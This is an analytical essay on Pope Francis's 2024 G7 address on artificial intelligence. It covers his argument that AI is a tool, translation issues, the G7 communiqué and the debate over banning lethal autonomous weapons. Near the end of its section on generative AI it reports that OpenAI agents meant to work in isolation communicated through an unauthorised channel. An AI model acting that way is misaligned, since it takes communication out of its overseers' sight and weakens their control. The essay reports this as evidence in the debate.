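# Pope Francis's 2024 address to the G7 on artificial intelligence

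## What Francis told the G7, and what he left unread

On 14 June 2024 Pope Francis spoke about artificial intelligence to the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), an annual forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union also takes part. He was the first pope to address a G7 summit, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Pope Francis urges ban on lethal AI weapons in historic G7 speech*, published in the South China Morning Post. Francis, who was 87, argued that AI is a tool, as flint knives were, but a unique kind of tool. He wanted people to keep the power to decide, and he told the politicians that it was their job to make good use of AI possible. Headlines focused on his demand for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

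The summit met at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Puglia (Apulia in English), the heel of Italy. Italy held the G7 presidency that year, and its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, invited Francis to the session on AI. The Holy See has no seat in the G7, but its earlier work on AI probably best explains the invitation. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, had helped launch the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles, and Francis had devoted his peace message for 2024 to AI.

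Francis arrived by helicopter at 12.10 and left at 20.43, according to the Holy See Press Office's bulletin *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024). In between, he held nine private meetings, including ones with Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Joe Biden, and opened the joint session at 14.55. His audience extended well beyond the G7 governments. The leaders of ten other countries, including Algeria, Argentina, Kenya and Türkiye, took part in the summit, as did the heads of the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The National (2024) reported that Sheikh Mohamed of the United Arab Emirates, King Abdullah of Jordan and Narendra Modi of India were among the guests.

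The full address is available in English as Francis's *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024). Francis began by describing AI as a product of human inventiveness, which is a gift of God, and said that people greet it with both enthusiasm and fear. He called AI above all a tool. Human beings have always dealt with their surroundings through tools, which he called the "techno-human condition", and have also used them to hurt each other. But he considered AI a tool *sui generis*, in a class of its own, because it can adapt to a task and make choices independently of its user. He distinguished these choices from decisions, which only people can make, and said that decisions must stay with people, above all the decision to kill. A long middle part explains how AI works and how it misleads, with examples from prisons, chatbots and students' essays. Francis then turned to human dignity, held that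 no innovation is neutral, and endorsed the Rome Call and "algor-ethics", his name for building ethical principles into algorithms. The last part is about politics. Francis worried about the "technocratic paradigm", his term for letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions, and he wanted politicians to stop AI from reinforcing it.

### Two earlier papal texts

Francis drew on older material, which he cited in his footnotes. In the footnote to his sentence about enthusiasm and fear, he credited Paul VI with noticing the same ambivalence on 19 June 1964, nearly sixty years earlier. Paul VI was speaking to the staff of a centre for automated language analysis at the Aloysianum, a Jesuit college in Gallarate, near Milan, where the Jesuit Roberto Busa was using computers to index the works of Thomas Aquinas. Rosetti (2014) reported on a memorial article about Busa whose title pairs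 a "mechanical brain" with a "spiritual brain", a pairing its authors took from Paul VI's words at the 1964 audience.

Paul VI already knew the machines. As archbishop of Milan, Giovanni Battista Montini had blessed the Aloysianum's computers, and Time magazine quoted his remarks. He said automation might at first seem to push man further from the contemplation of God. "But this isn't so. It mustn't be so." He sounds much less sure in the second sentence than in the first. In a May 1974 speech, published in Italian (Holy See, 1974), he recalled the 1964 audience and the marvel that science and technology had produced in this field. He was still astonished to see the most advanced technology combined with the work of Aquinas.

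Francis took little from Paul VI beyond a precedent for mixed feelings and proof that popes had been thinking about computers for a while. His argument that AI is a new kind of tool doesn't depend on the 1964 reference.

Francis drew far more on his own *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, dated 8 December 2023, his message for the World Day of Peace, which the Catholic Church keeps on 1 January. Six of the eighteen footnotes in the full G7 address refer to it. The opening quotation, with its verse from Exodus about skill "in every craft", is copied from it word for word. The idea that AI can deal only with what people have put into numbers also comes from the message, where Francis wrote of an "inaccessible residue" that escapes every attempt at measurement. He had mentioned the prediction of reoffending there too, in a list with mortgages, job applications and asylum claims, and he expanded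 it into a worked example for the G7.

One of the six references gives weak support for Francis's claim that AI can make choices independently of a person. It points to the third part of the peace message, which has a heading about machines that "learn" by themselves, but the text under it concerns hallucinating chatbots, disinformation and privacy, and contains no argument about independent choice. A page later in that December message, Francis had written that the purpose and meaning of what machines do "will continue to be determined or enabled by human beings". In the text prepared for the G7 in June, he wrote that neither users nor programmers would fully control the good use of advanced AI. Both statements can be true, since people may set a machine's purpose and still lose control of what it does, but the June text goes further than the December one.

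His demands also changed. In December he urged nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He left that out of the G7 address, which is odd because the leaders he was addressing could negotiate one. His demand on weapons became stronger, going from human oversight to a ban.

### The long version and the short one

Francis began by thanking the leaders for their attention and telling them that he had a long version and a short version with him and would read only the short one. The Holy See Press Office published both in the same bulletin. The long version, the prepared text, comes first, in Italian and seven translations. The short version, the delivered text, is about half as long and takes up the last four of the bulletin's 53 pages. It appears only in Italian, and the press office labelled it a working transcript.

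Francis kept much of the address in the shortened version he read aloud, including the title phrase, the techno-human condition and the words "sui generis". He kept the distinction between choosing and deciding but left out its digression into Greek philosophy. He read the weapons appeal unchanged, kept the endorsement of the Rome Call, and said twice that no innovation is neutral.

What he skipped includes some of the most quotable and most technical matter in the prepared text:

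- the flint knives that cut hides and killed people, and the fusion energy that could power the planet or burn it;
- the contrast between a knife, which its user controls, and AI, which can adapt and choose independently;
- the warning that neither users nor programmers will fully control the good use of advanced AI, with the forecast that AI programs will soon communicate directly to improve their performance;
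- the whole section on how AI works, from algorithms to generative AI.

Francis also left out smaller passages, including the sentence on enthusiasm and fear, with its Paul VI footnote, and a line calling for AI to become a "bulwark" against the technocratic paradigm. He also omitted a reply to the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, whom he cited for the view that humans make tools to compensate for a deficiency.

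The cuts removed Francis's explanation of why AI differs from other tools. In the prepared text, he described knives and fusion, then wrote that AI, *however*, is a more complex tool, almost one *sui generis*, because it can adapt to its task and make choices without its user. In the delivered text, he said that talking about technology means talking about ethics, then turned directly to AI with the words "and this is true to a greater degree", which replaced the contrast with a comparison. His listeners heard that AI was in a class of its own, but not why. The closest he came to explaining it was the weaker claim that machines *seem* able to choose independently.

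Francis announced that a longer version existed, and the Vatican published it that day as his prepared address, so the unread passages should not be treated as withdrawn. The prepared text is the better guide to his considered argument, but only the delivered text shows what the leaders heard. People have confused the two from the start. Some press reports said he spoke the flint line, an easy mistake because reporters who could not follow the Italian had only the long text to quote from.

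Francis also added remarks as he spoke. He told the leaders that a pope had once called politics the highest form of charity. When he quoted a complaint about corrupt and inefficient politicians, he added "not all of them: some" as a courtesy to the leaders. He misread "technocratic paradigm" as "democratic", and the transcriber recorded the slip in brackets. When he quoted his own encyclical *Laudato Si'* on the need to redirect human creativity without stopping it, he added "nor artificial intelligence", so that the sentence ruled out stopping AI as well. This addition was one of the clearest signs that day that he had not come to ask for a halt.

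Francis also added a book recommendation. He said that there is always a temptation to make everything uniform, and that it reminded him of Robert Hugh Benson's *Lord of the World* (1907), an English novel he called "interesting" and described as being about a future without politics. In the novel, a humanist world government persecutes the Church. The remark fits a worry that he did read out, that AI may impose uniform models of the person, the economy and culture.

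### "Affascinante e tremendo"

The Italian original is titled *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo* (Francis, 2024), which the official English version translates as "an exciting and fearsome tool". LatestLY, an Indian news site, ran a wire story based on Al Jazeera's report that described AI as "both a fascinating and terrifying technology".

"Fascinating" is closer to the Italian than "exciting". *Affascinante* suggests something that draws people in and holds them, and *tremendo* can mean dreadful or awe-inspiring as well as frightening. Readers of theology may be reminded of Rudolf Otto, the German scholar who described the experience of the holy as a mystery both *tremendum* and *fascinans*. Francis did not cite Otto, and the resemblance may be accidental. The official English title recalls the "excitement" and "fear" of an earlier paragraph, so it reads as a summary of the public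 mood, whereas the Italian uses separate and stronger words.

The wire version is also flawed, because it translates *strumento*, "tool", as "technology". This matters because Francis built the whole address on the word. Another choice by the official translators affects the later debate about weapons. They translated *controllo significativo*, "meaningful control", as "proper human control", so a reader who knows the arms-control phrase "meaningful human control" could miss that Francis was using it.

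### What the leaders put in writing

The G7 leaders issued one joint document, the Apulia communiqué. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 19,795 words in it, nearly double the average for earlier summits. Only one sentence mentions Francis, and in it the leaders say they are grateful for his presence and "for his contribution".

The G7 leaders said a good deal about AI, most of it administrative. They promised to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and to make their national rules work together more easily. They backed the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. That process had produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and the leaders planned a reporting framework to monitor the code and a "brand" to identify participating organisations. They also announced an action plan on AI at work and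 welcomed an Italian hub, run with the United Nations Development Programme, to support AI in developing countries. The AI section of their communiqué does not mention the Rome Call.

The communiqué has one short paragraph on military AI. In it, the G7 leaders recognised "the need for a framework for responsible development and use" and encouraged more states to endorse two existing political texts, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and the REAIM Call to Action, named after a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. They also wanted military AI to comply with international humanitarian law. Neither that paragraph nor the separate section on disarmament, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and outer space, mentions autonomous weapons, and the communiqué does not call for a ban. Officials negotiate such documents well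 before the leaders meet, so the omission was hardly a reply to Francis's appeal.

The leaders came close to Francis's position on one point, writing that AI systems "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges". His text warned about the same danger in programs that help judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home, because the program's output risks becoming the final decision on a person's future. This warning was in the section on how AI works, which he did not read aloud.

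## From flint knives to fusion: the argument that AI is a tool

Francis wanted the G7 leaders to think about AI by way of much older inventions. The reasoning takes up about a page of the prepared text, and its best-known lines, on flint and fusion, are among those he did not read aloud. Put in logical order, Francis argued as follows:

1. People have always dealt with their surroundings through tools, so nobody can separate human history from the history of tools.
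2. People make tools because they are open to what lies beyond them, and not because they lack something.
3. They are also free, and they have often turned that freedom against themselves and the planet. Any tool can go the same way.
4. Flint knives cut hides for clothing, and people also killed each other with them. Fusion could supply clean energy or reduce the planet to "a pile of ashes".
5. AI is a tool too, so the good or harm it brings will depend on how people use it.

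Francis began with the fifth point and offered the others in support of it. He then added a qualification, calling AI a tool almost *sui generis*, and most of the difficulties in the argument come from that qualification.

### Who first wrote of a "techno-human condition"

The phrase comes up earlier in *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011), a book on human enhancement by Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, American scholars of technology and science policy. They held that humans have evolved together with their technologies since prehistory, but that people now transform themselves "from the inside out" while also remaking the Earth.

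Allenby and Sarewitz sorted technology into three levels. At Level I, a tool does a job reliably, as when an aeroplane takes a passenger to another city. At Level II, the aeroplane belongs to a system of airlines, airports and regulations, and nobody could predict that system's behaviour by studying an aeroplane. Level III is the changing Earth, with its societies and climate, where the effects of technology are too tangled to forecast. In a Czech review of their book, Eva Žáčková noted their complaint that people overlook the difference in kind between Levels II and III, and their refusal to join the debate over whether enhancing human beings is a duty or a wrong.

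In Italy the phrase "techno-human condition" is most closely associated with Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan moral theologian who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He wrote the book *Homo Faber: The Techno-Human Condition* and an essay whose title includes *ulteriorità*, a rare word that Francis also used. The day after Francis spoke, Benanti (2024) explained the speech in Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper. He presented the techno-human condition as the view of technology underlying everything Francis said about AI, and did not claim any part in writing the speech.

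How much Benanti contributed is uncertain. Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol (2024), who interviewed him for the French newspaper La Croix on the eve of the session, introduced him as the theologian who had advised the pope on AI. In a report carried by the Jesuit magazine America, Benanti said that he helped clarify technical terms for Francis. He was more guarded in Roland Berger's *The Pope’s AI guru on the human impact of tech*, where he denied that he whispered in the pope's ear and said that consultants like him write documents when the Holy See asks them a specific question. A commentator in Il Sussidiario's *PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale* thought it obvious that someone with more technical knowledge had written large parts of the speech. That is an inference, though a reasonable one about almost any head of state. Francis's footnotes cite neither Benanti nor the two Americans,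 and the shared vocabulary is only suggestive.

### Do people make tools because they lack something?

Francis cited Arnold Gehlen to disagree with him. Gehlen argued in *Der Mensch* (1940) that humans are deficient animals, born without fur, natural weapons or dependable instincts. In his view, they survive by reworking their surroundings and using tools in place of the organs they lack.

Francis replied that "a careful and objective view" shows the opposite. In his account, people live in a state of *ulteriorità*, which the official translators rendered as "outwardness", meaning that they lean towards what is outside them. Their openness to other people and to God, their culture, beauty and technical skill all come from this. Technology is therefore a trace of that outwardness. The English version calls it "a sign of our orientation towards the future", which is a poor translation because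 the Italian word concerns God and other people at least as much as the future.

He asserted this more than he argued for it, and his own first example fits Gehlen's view rather well. People who cut hides for clothing needed the clothing because they had no fur. The two views are also compatible, since people can act from both need and curiosity. The best defense of Francis is probably that need explains why people first made clothes but not why they decorated them.

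The choice still matters, because if tools only fill gaps, a machine that reasons better than people do fills one more, and it is hard to say where anyone should stop. The view that tools come from openness to others gives us reason to ask whether each tool serves others. Francis needed this second view because he went on to write that tools have a *vocazione*, a calling, to serve humanity.

Stefano Fontana, a Catholic critic, thought the whole foundation too thin. In Daily Compass' *The Pope at the G7, an opportunity missed* (2024), he complained that the speech had many useless technicalities and no reference to God or natural law. Francis did refer to God, in his opening lines and again in the passage on openness. But Fontana had a point about the foundation, because the speech gives only one paragraph to its claim about what human beings are, and that paragraph offers little to persuade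 a reader who does not already share it.

### Where the knife comparison fails

Francis argued that whether a knife is used for good depends only on the person holding it, whereas AI, "if designed this way", can make its own choices about how to reach a goal.

This weakens the argument from history. The history of tools since flint is good evidence that people will misuse AI, as they have misused every other tool. But it cannot show that good people will get good results from AI, which follows only if the tool does what its user intends. Francis knew this, which is why he went on to warn that nobody would fully control the good use of advanced AI. The statement that "the benefits or harm depend on its use" therefore means something different for advanced AI than for a knife.

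Francis added that even simple tools had shaped the people who made them, since knives helped people survive the cold but also led them to "the art of warfare". No single holder of a knife chose warfare as a way of life. In a footnote he credited Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, and John Culkin, a Jesuit when he popularised McLuhan's work in the 1960s. Culkin wrote the line that people often attribute to McLuhan: "We shape our tools and thereafter they shape us." Francis took from them the idea that AI, as a more complex tool, will shape its makers even more than the knife did.

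So the address contains two accounts of tools. In one, a person uses an object to do good or harm. In the other, whole societies change around an object in ways nobody chose. The second is much closer to what Allenby and Sarewitz meant by their higher levels, and it is the better guide to AI.

### The bomb came first

Fusion has been developed much further as a weapon than as a source of energy, although Francis wrote that it "could be used" for clean energy or to destroy the planet, as though both possibilities were equally open. The United States tested the first full hydrogen bomb design in 1952. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the electricity grid as the reaction released.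 The facility's main job is to help the United States maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them.

Fusion weapons, the harmful use in Francis's example, had existed for more than seventy years by 2026, but fusion power was still experimental and no power station ran on it. Under one of the most ambitious contracts, the American company Helion was to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.

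Fusion also differs from the knife in that the weapon and the power source are separate machines. The same flint blade could cut a hide or a throat, but nobody can turn a fusion reactor into a hydrogen bomb by running it badly, even though the two share some physics. Governments determined which came first when they decided what to fund. The harm depended on design and money well before it depended on anyone's use, which makes fusion a weak illustration of "it depends on how we use it" but a good one of Francis's later statement that no innovation is neutral.

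### Can a tool depend on its use and still not be neutral?

In the official English version, Francis wrote that "it goes without saying" that the benefits or harm of AI will depend on its use. The Italian, *viene spontaneo affermare*, is closer to "one naturally wants to say", which sounds as if a correction will follow. But he confirmed the thought in the next sentence and corrected it only pages later, where he wrote that technology is "born for a purpose", that it always arranges power so that some people can act and others cannot, and that it carries the worldview of those who developed it.

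The two claims conflict if read strictly. If everything depends on use, a tool's makers have little responsibility once they have handed it over, but a tool that arranges power also affects people who never use it. When Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol asked Benanti about neutrality, he gave the example of the car, which a century ago helped to create public spaces made for cars, whether or not a given person wanted to drive. He also said that the algorithm that booked vaccination appointments in Italy during the Covid-19 pandemic shifted power. The algorithm is the better example for AI because it shifted power without anyone having to misuse it.

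The claims are compatible if "depends on its use" does not mean "depends only on its use". Francis wrote "only" about the knife and never about AI. But this makes the first claim much weaker, since almost anyone would agree that use matters to some extent. Benanti was not entirely consistent on this point. He said that no technology is neutral, making clear that he did not mean technologies are bad. In the same interview he said that one can hold a firm opinion about an ideology but not about a technology. If some technologies arrange power unjustly, it is hard to see why nobody should hold a firm opinion about them.

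Seven months after the summit, two Vatican departments set out the argument more clearly in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Francis approved. They kept the claims that technical activity "is not neutral in character" and that AI, like any product of human creativity, can serve good or bad ends. They added that a moral judgement has to cover the ends, the means, and the picture of the human person built into the system. By these criteria, a program could fail even when a well-meaning person uses it for a good purpose, for example because it treats people as sets of data. The address suggested this without stating it explicitly.

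### Tool or agent?

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari rejected the word "tool" for AI in *Nexus*, published three months after the summit. He used nearly the same examples as Francis. He argued that knives and bombs do not decide whom to kill, and that people always made those decisions themselves. AI can process information and make decisions by itself, so he considered it an agent rather than a tool.

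Francis had already conceded most of the facts on which this rests, including that machines make independent choices, though he denied that these choices amount to decisions, a distinction that matters most for weapons. The remaining disagreement is about what the word "agent" implies, and the best reply is in *Antiqua et Nova*. There the Vatican held that only the human being is truly a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences. AI systems may follow paths that nobody can reconstruct, but they "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". The note also quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". The practical worry is that a company could avoid responsibility for damage done by its product by blaming the AI as an agent.

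Calling AI a tool is a strong answer to the question of who must answer for it, but a much weaker answer to the question of control, because Harari's concern does not require AI to have a conscience. A guard dog is not a moral agent either, but it can still bite the wrong person. The Vatican partly admitted this in the same paragraph as the line about assigned goals, warning that people's control over such systems "may effectively diminish" as the systems learn more independently.

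The note still calls generative AI "a tool, not a person" and holds that AI, like any tool, extends human power. It also repeats John Paul II's warning that people can turn the world into a garden or "a pile of rubble", which makes the same point as the address's sentence about fusion.

### How Leo XIV changed the argument

Francis died in April 2025. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (the weightiest kind of papal letter), Francis's successor, Pope Leo XIV (2026), took up the subject. Like Francis, he refused to condemn technology, which he did not consider "inherently evil". He also kept Francis's point about neutrality, explaining that technology takes on the characteristics of those who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it". Users come last on that list, after the people who design and pay for the technology, which removes much of the tension in Francis's text.

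The larger changes come between paragraphs 92 and 104. Francis had called AI "above all else a tool", but Pope Leo XIV wrote that technology "is not simply a tool", and that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". The second remark accurately describes how developers work. They choose the data and training method for a large model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and then test the result, which they understand only in part.

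On this view, if people grow AI systems more than they build them, some of the systems' independence arises without anyone designing it. Careful designers could not simply leave it out, even though Francis's view that AI would choose independently "if designed this way" could suggest that they might. The comparison with a knife then hardly applies, because people do not grow knives.

An article in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, took the encyclical to mean that AI creates "a whole new social environment" rather than being one tool among many. An essay in The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and public life, went further than Leo had, arguing that nobody mistakes the internet for anything but a tool, whereas AI is "strange and uncanny". Leo's "not simply" is more cautious. It still treats AI as partly a tool, and so preserves Francis's main point in calling it one, that people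 remain answerable for it.

### Two statements that later events have tested

Francis's claim that generative AI is not really "generative" was doubtful in 2024 and is false now. He wrote that it searches large stores of data, repeats what it finds in an appealing form, and treats ideas as more valid the more often they appear. He concluded that it "does not develop new analyses or concepts".

Francis's description of the mechanism was already inaccurate in 2024. A language model can use a search engine, but it normally composes answers from patterns it learned in training rather than looking up passages and repackaging them. Francis was right that repetition matters, since a model tends to reproduce whatever is common in its training data.

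The conclusion did not hold past May 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A general-purpose model found the disproof during a test on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to OpenAI, this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The case is especially awkward for Francis's account because the conjecture had been repeated in the literature for decades, and a system that treated the most repeated claims as true would have endorsed it.

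OpenAI later published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results that settled or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems in fields from group theory to cryptography. In October it published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

A defender of Francis might answer that a proof is not a concept, and that AI is only doing the laborious work. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, expected a similar division of labour in an IEEE Spectrum profile quoted by Willison (2026), with humans doing the creative parts of large projects and AI doing most of the "technical grunt work". But the Erdős result does not fit that division, because the model found the proof itself.

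Henry Yuen raised a better objection in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* after reading one of the ten proofs. He complained that the write-up dwelt on routine preliminaries and then introduced its crucial step as if it were obvious, and that the computer-checked version gave him no understanding. This is a serious complaint about explanation, and in making it he assumes that the proof had new ideas, which the write-up should have put first.

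The Vatican had shifted its position somewhat by January 2025, when *Antiqua et Nova* granted that AI can "suggest novel solutions" its programmers had not anticipated. Francis's worry about students is more convincing than the theory he attached to it, because a student who hands in an essay they did not think through has not done the exercise, however original the essay is.

In the unread text, Francis also forecast that AI programs would before long communicate directly with each other, which he thought "highly likely" and expected to weaken human control further. In August 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another through an unauthorised channel. The forecast proved right within about two years, and it was right because Francis had stopped treating AI as a tool like a knife.

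## The call to ban lethal autonomous weapons

Francis granted that AI can make choices without its user, but he distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine, he wrote, makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either well-defined criteria or statistical inferences. A gun that fires at anything approaching a ship above a set speed applies a fixed criterion. A drone that attacks because an image resembles the tanks in its training data relies on a statistical inference. People choose in these ways too, but they can also decide, which requires practical evaluation and what Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Francis concluded that decisions must always stay with people, including any decision to kill.

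Francis gave *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, only one sentence, and the idea needs more. Aristotle thought it required experience of particular cases, which is why he said the young can be good at geometry without being wise. This supports Francis's argument less than it once would have, because a system trained on millions of examples has something like that experience. Aristotle's other requirement, that a wise person care about the right goals, supports it more. He called someone who is skilled at reaching any goal, good or bad, merely clever. A targeting program may be extremely clever in this sense, but it does not care whether its goal justifies killing someone.

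A critic could argue that if machines only choose and never decide, then the commander who launches an autonomous weapon has made the decision, and a person has stayed in charge. Whether this is true depends on how much the commander decided. An officer who orders a strike on a lorry she has been watching has decided to attack that lorry and its driver. If she instead releases a drone to attack any military vehicle it finds in a valley over the next six hours, she has decided on a policy, and the drone chooses whom to kill under it. Francis seems to have had the second case in mind, because he wrote in Italian that no machine should ever choose *whether* to take a human life, using the verb he had just assigned to machines.

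### What exactly did he ask for?

Francis asked the leaders to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons, to ban their use, and to begin with a concrete commitment to more human control. He did not ask them to ban making or owning the weapons.

The official English version of Francis's address makes a ban on lethal autonomous weapons sound more distant than his Italian does. The English, in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), has "ultimately ban their use". In Italian, Francis wrote *per bandirne l'uso*, "in order to ban their use", without "ultimately", and wanted the work on human control to start *già*, "already".

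The English translation also loses the word "meaningful" in Francis's references to human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought "meaningful human control" into the arms-control debate in 2013, and it has since become "a priority for many States", according to the United Nations disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. It means that a person must have enough information, enough time and a real ability to intervene, and must answer for the result. The official English uses "proper" in both places where Francis used the adjective. That is closer to the language of the Pentagon, whose policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have long preferred their own phrase to "meaningful human control", and the English version favors their position, though the translators probably did not intend this.

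The word "meaningful" matters because a person can be present and still control almost nothing. In April 2024, two months before the summit, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about twenty seconds on each target that a program called Lavender suggested in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that such systems were merely tools for its analysts. Lavender did not fire weapons, so a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would not cover it, but the demand for meaningful control would if the report was accurate.

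### Why Francis went further on nuclear weapons

The Holy See belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. In 2014 it was one of the first five states to call for a ban, and the following year its diplomats submitted a long paper arguing for one. Francis's request in June 2024 restated existing Vatican policy, but now a pope was making it in person to heads of government. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) rightly presents the later encyclical as the continuation of years of appeals.

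Francis had asked for much more on nuclear weapons. At the peace memorial in Hiroshima on 24 November 2019, he called the use of atomic energy for war immoral, "just as the possessing of nuclear weapons is immoral". This broke with the position of John Paul II, who told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. By 2019 the Holy See had ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, making, owning and using them.

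The difference in scope makes some sense because a nuclear deterrent works through possession. Its owner threatens people without firing it, so a ban on use alone would leave the threat in place. Autonomous weapons do not depend on a standing threat. The two weapons are also wrong for different reasons. A nuclear bomb kills indiscriminately however carefully a president deliberates, whereas Francis objected to an autonomous drone because no person judges each killing. He might have accepted the same drone with a competent operator, or at least considered it no worse than other weapons.

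But a ban on use alone has a weakness, because armies that already have a weapon and have trained with it will be tempted to use it when they are losing. Francis's request to "reconsider" development suggests he saw this, though he did not say what reconsidering should lead to.

### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire even when that risks its own destruction. The United States made a related argument in a paper of 4 November 2026 for the CCW. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the Geneva talks, the paper said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need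 for new legal limits.

In July 2026 the American political scientist Craig Albert disagreed with the Vatican's position and argued for responsible military AI. Catholics can find support for this view in their own tradition of just war teaching, which requires soldiers to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. If tests showed that a machine did both better than a frightened young soldier, a Catholic commander would need a good reason to refuse it.

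Part of the reply is empirical. A flaw in a program is present in every copy, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly, whereas a soldier's mistake is usually isolated. Tests are also a poor guide to how a system will behave against people trying to fool it. Even so, it would be rash to assume that machines will never do better than soldiers.

Francis thought that a death no person had decided on was an offence against human dignity, even if the machine chose correctly. If the machines really did spare civilians, he would be asking people to accept some additional deaths in order to keep the decision to kill in human hands. Armies could keep much of the benefit Arkin hoped for by using software that can call off an attack when it detects children but cannot start one, though not when the human operator is too slow or has lost the radio link.

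The U.S. bishops' briefing *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026) gives another reply, taken from Leo XIV, that even a more careful weapon may do more harm in total if it makes war easier to start. Leo wrote that any technology that allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict. This is plausible, but it applies equally to artillery, long-range missiles and remotely piloted drones, so it is a better argument against attacking from a distance than against autonomous weapons.

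### Cheating, rivals and definitions

A ban would be difficult to verify because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. An army could make its drones autonomous with a software update after an inspection.

The CCW's 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons without providing for inspections, and 日本時事新聞 cites it as a case in which states banned a weapon before anyone used it. That precedent is encouraging but weak, because few armies badly wanted blinding lasers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A rule on use has one advantage over a rule on possession, because investigators can examine what happened. If armies had to record who approved each attack, a missing record would be evidence.

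Rivals who never join are a bigger problem. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, and 日本時事新聞 argued that one without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. The 1997 landmine treaty supports both sides. Although the United States, Russia and China never joined, the treaty made mines disreputable and most countries gave them up. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland later withdrew because they feared Russia, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. A ban that the most likely enemy has rejected may hold in peacetime but fail when a government feels threatened. Francis could rightly answer that an enemy's wrongdoing does not make the same act right, but governments also have a duty to protect their people, and he did not advise the G7 leaders on what to do if the two conflict.

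By late 2026, the objection that nobody can define "autonomous" was much weaker. The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) had provisionally defined these weapons in its *Rolling text* (2025) as an integrated combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. In September 2026, 128 countries accepted a text with a definition, as AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The final version excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack determines the specific target and the timing.

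Whether such weapons already exist also depends on the definition. AFP wrote that countries were already using weapons that can select targets and apply force by themselves. The Associated Press, in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), reported that the two organizations had not confirmed any use on the battlefield. Defensive guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles have existed for decades, and few people want to ban them. The argument is mostly about newer systems that might seek out and attack people.

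### Leo's conditions and the Red Cross's narrower ban

Leo XIV took up the subject in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In paragraph 197, which CCJR (2026), a council of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, has reproduced, he warned that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. He wanted "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare. In paragraph 198 he ruled that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". The USCCB briefing draws three conditions from paragraph 200:

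- a human being must be accountable, through a clear chain of responsibility;
- lethal force must stay under the control of self-aware, responsible people, and automated processes may not take it over;
- countries must build a shared framework that slows the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

Francis had asked for a ban on using one type of weapon. Leo's conditions apply to a kind of decision, whatever equipment is involved, so they reach further in one respect. An officer who approves a program's list of targets without examining it may well break them, even if no autonomous weapon has fired. The conditions also leave room for military AI that meets them, which Francis did not discuss. They still rule out the weapons Francis wanted banned, because a weapon that selects and kills people by itself plainly fails the second condition.

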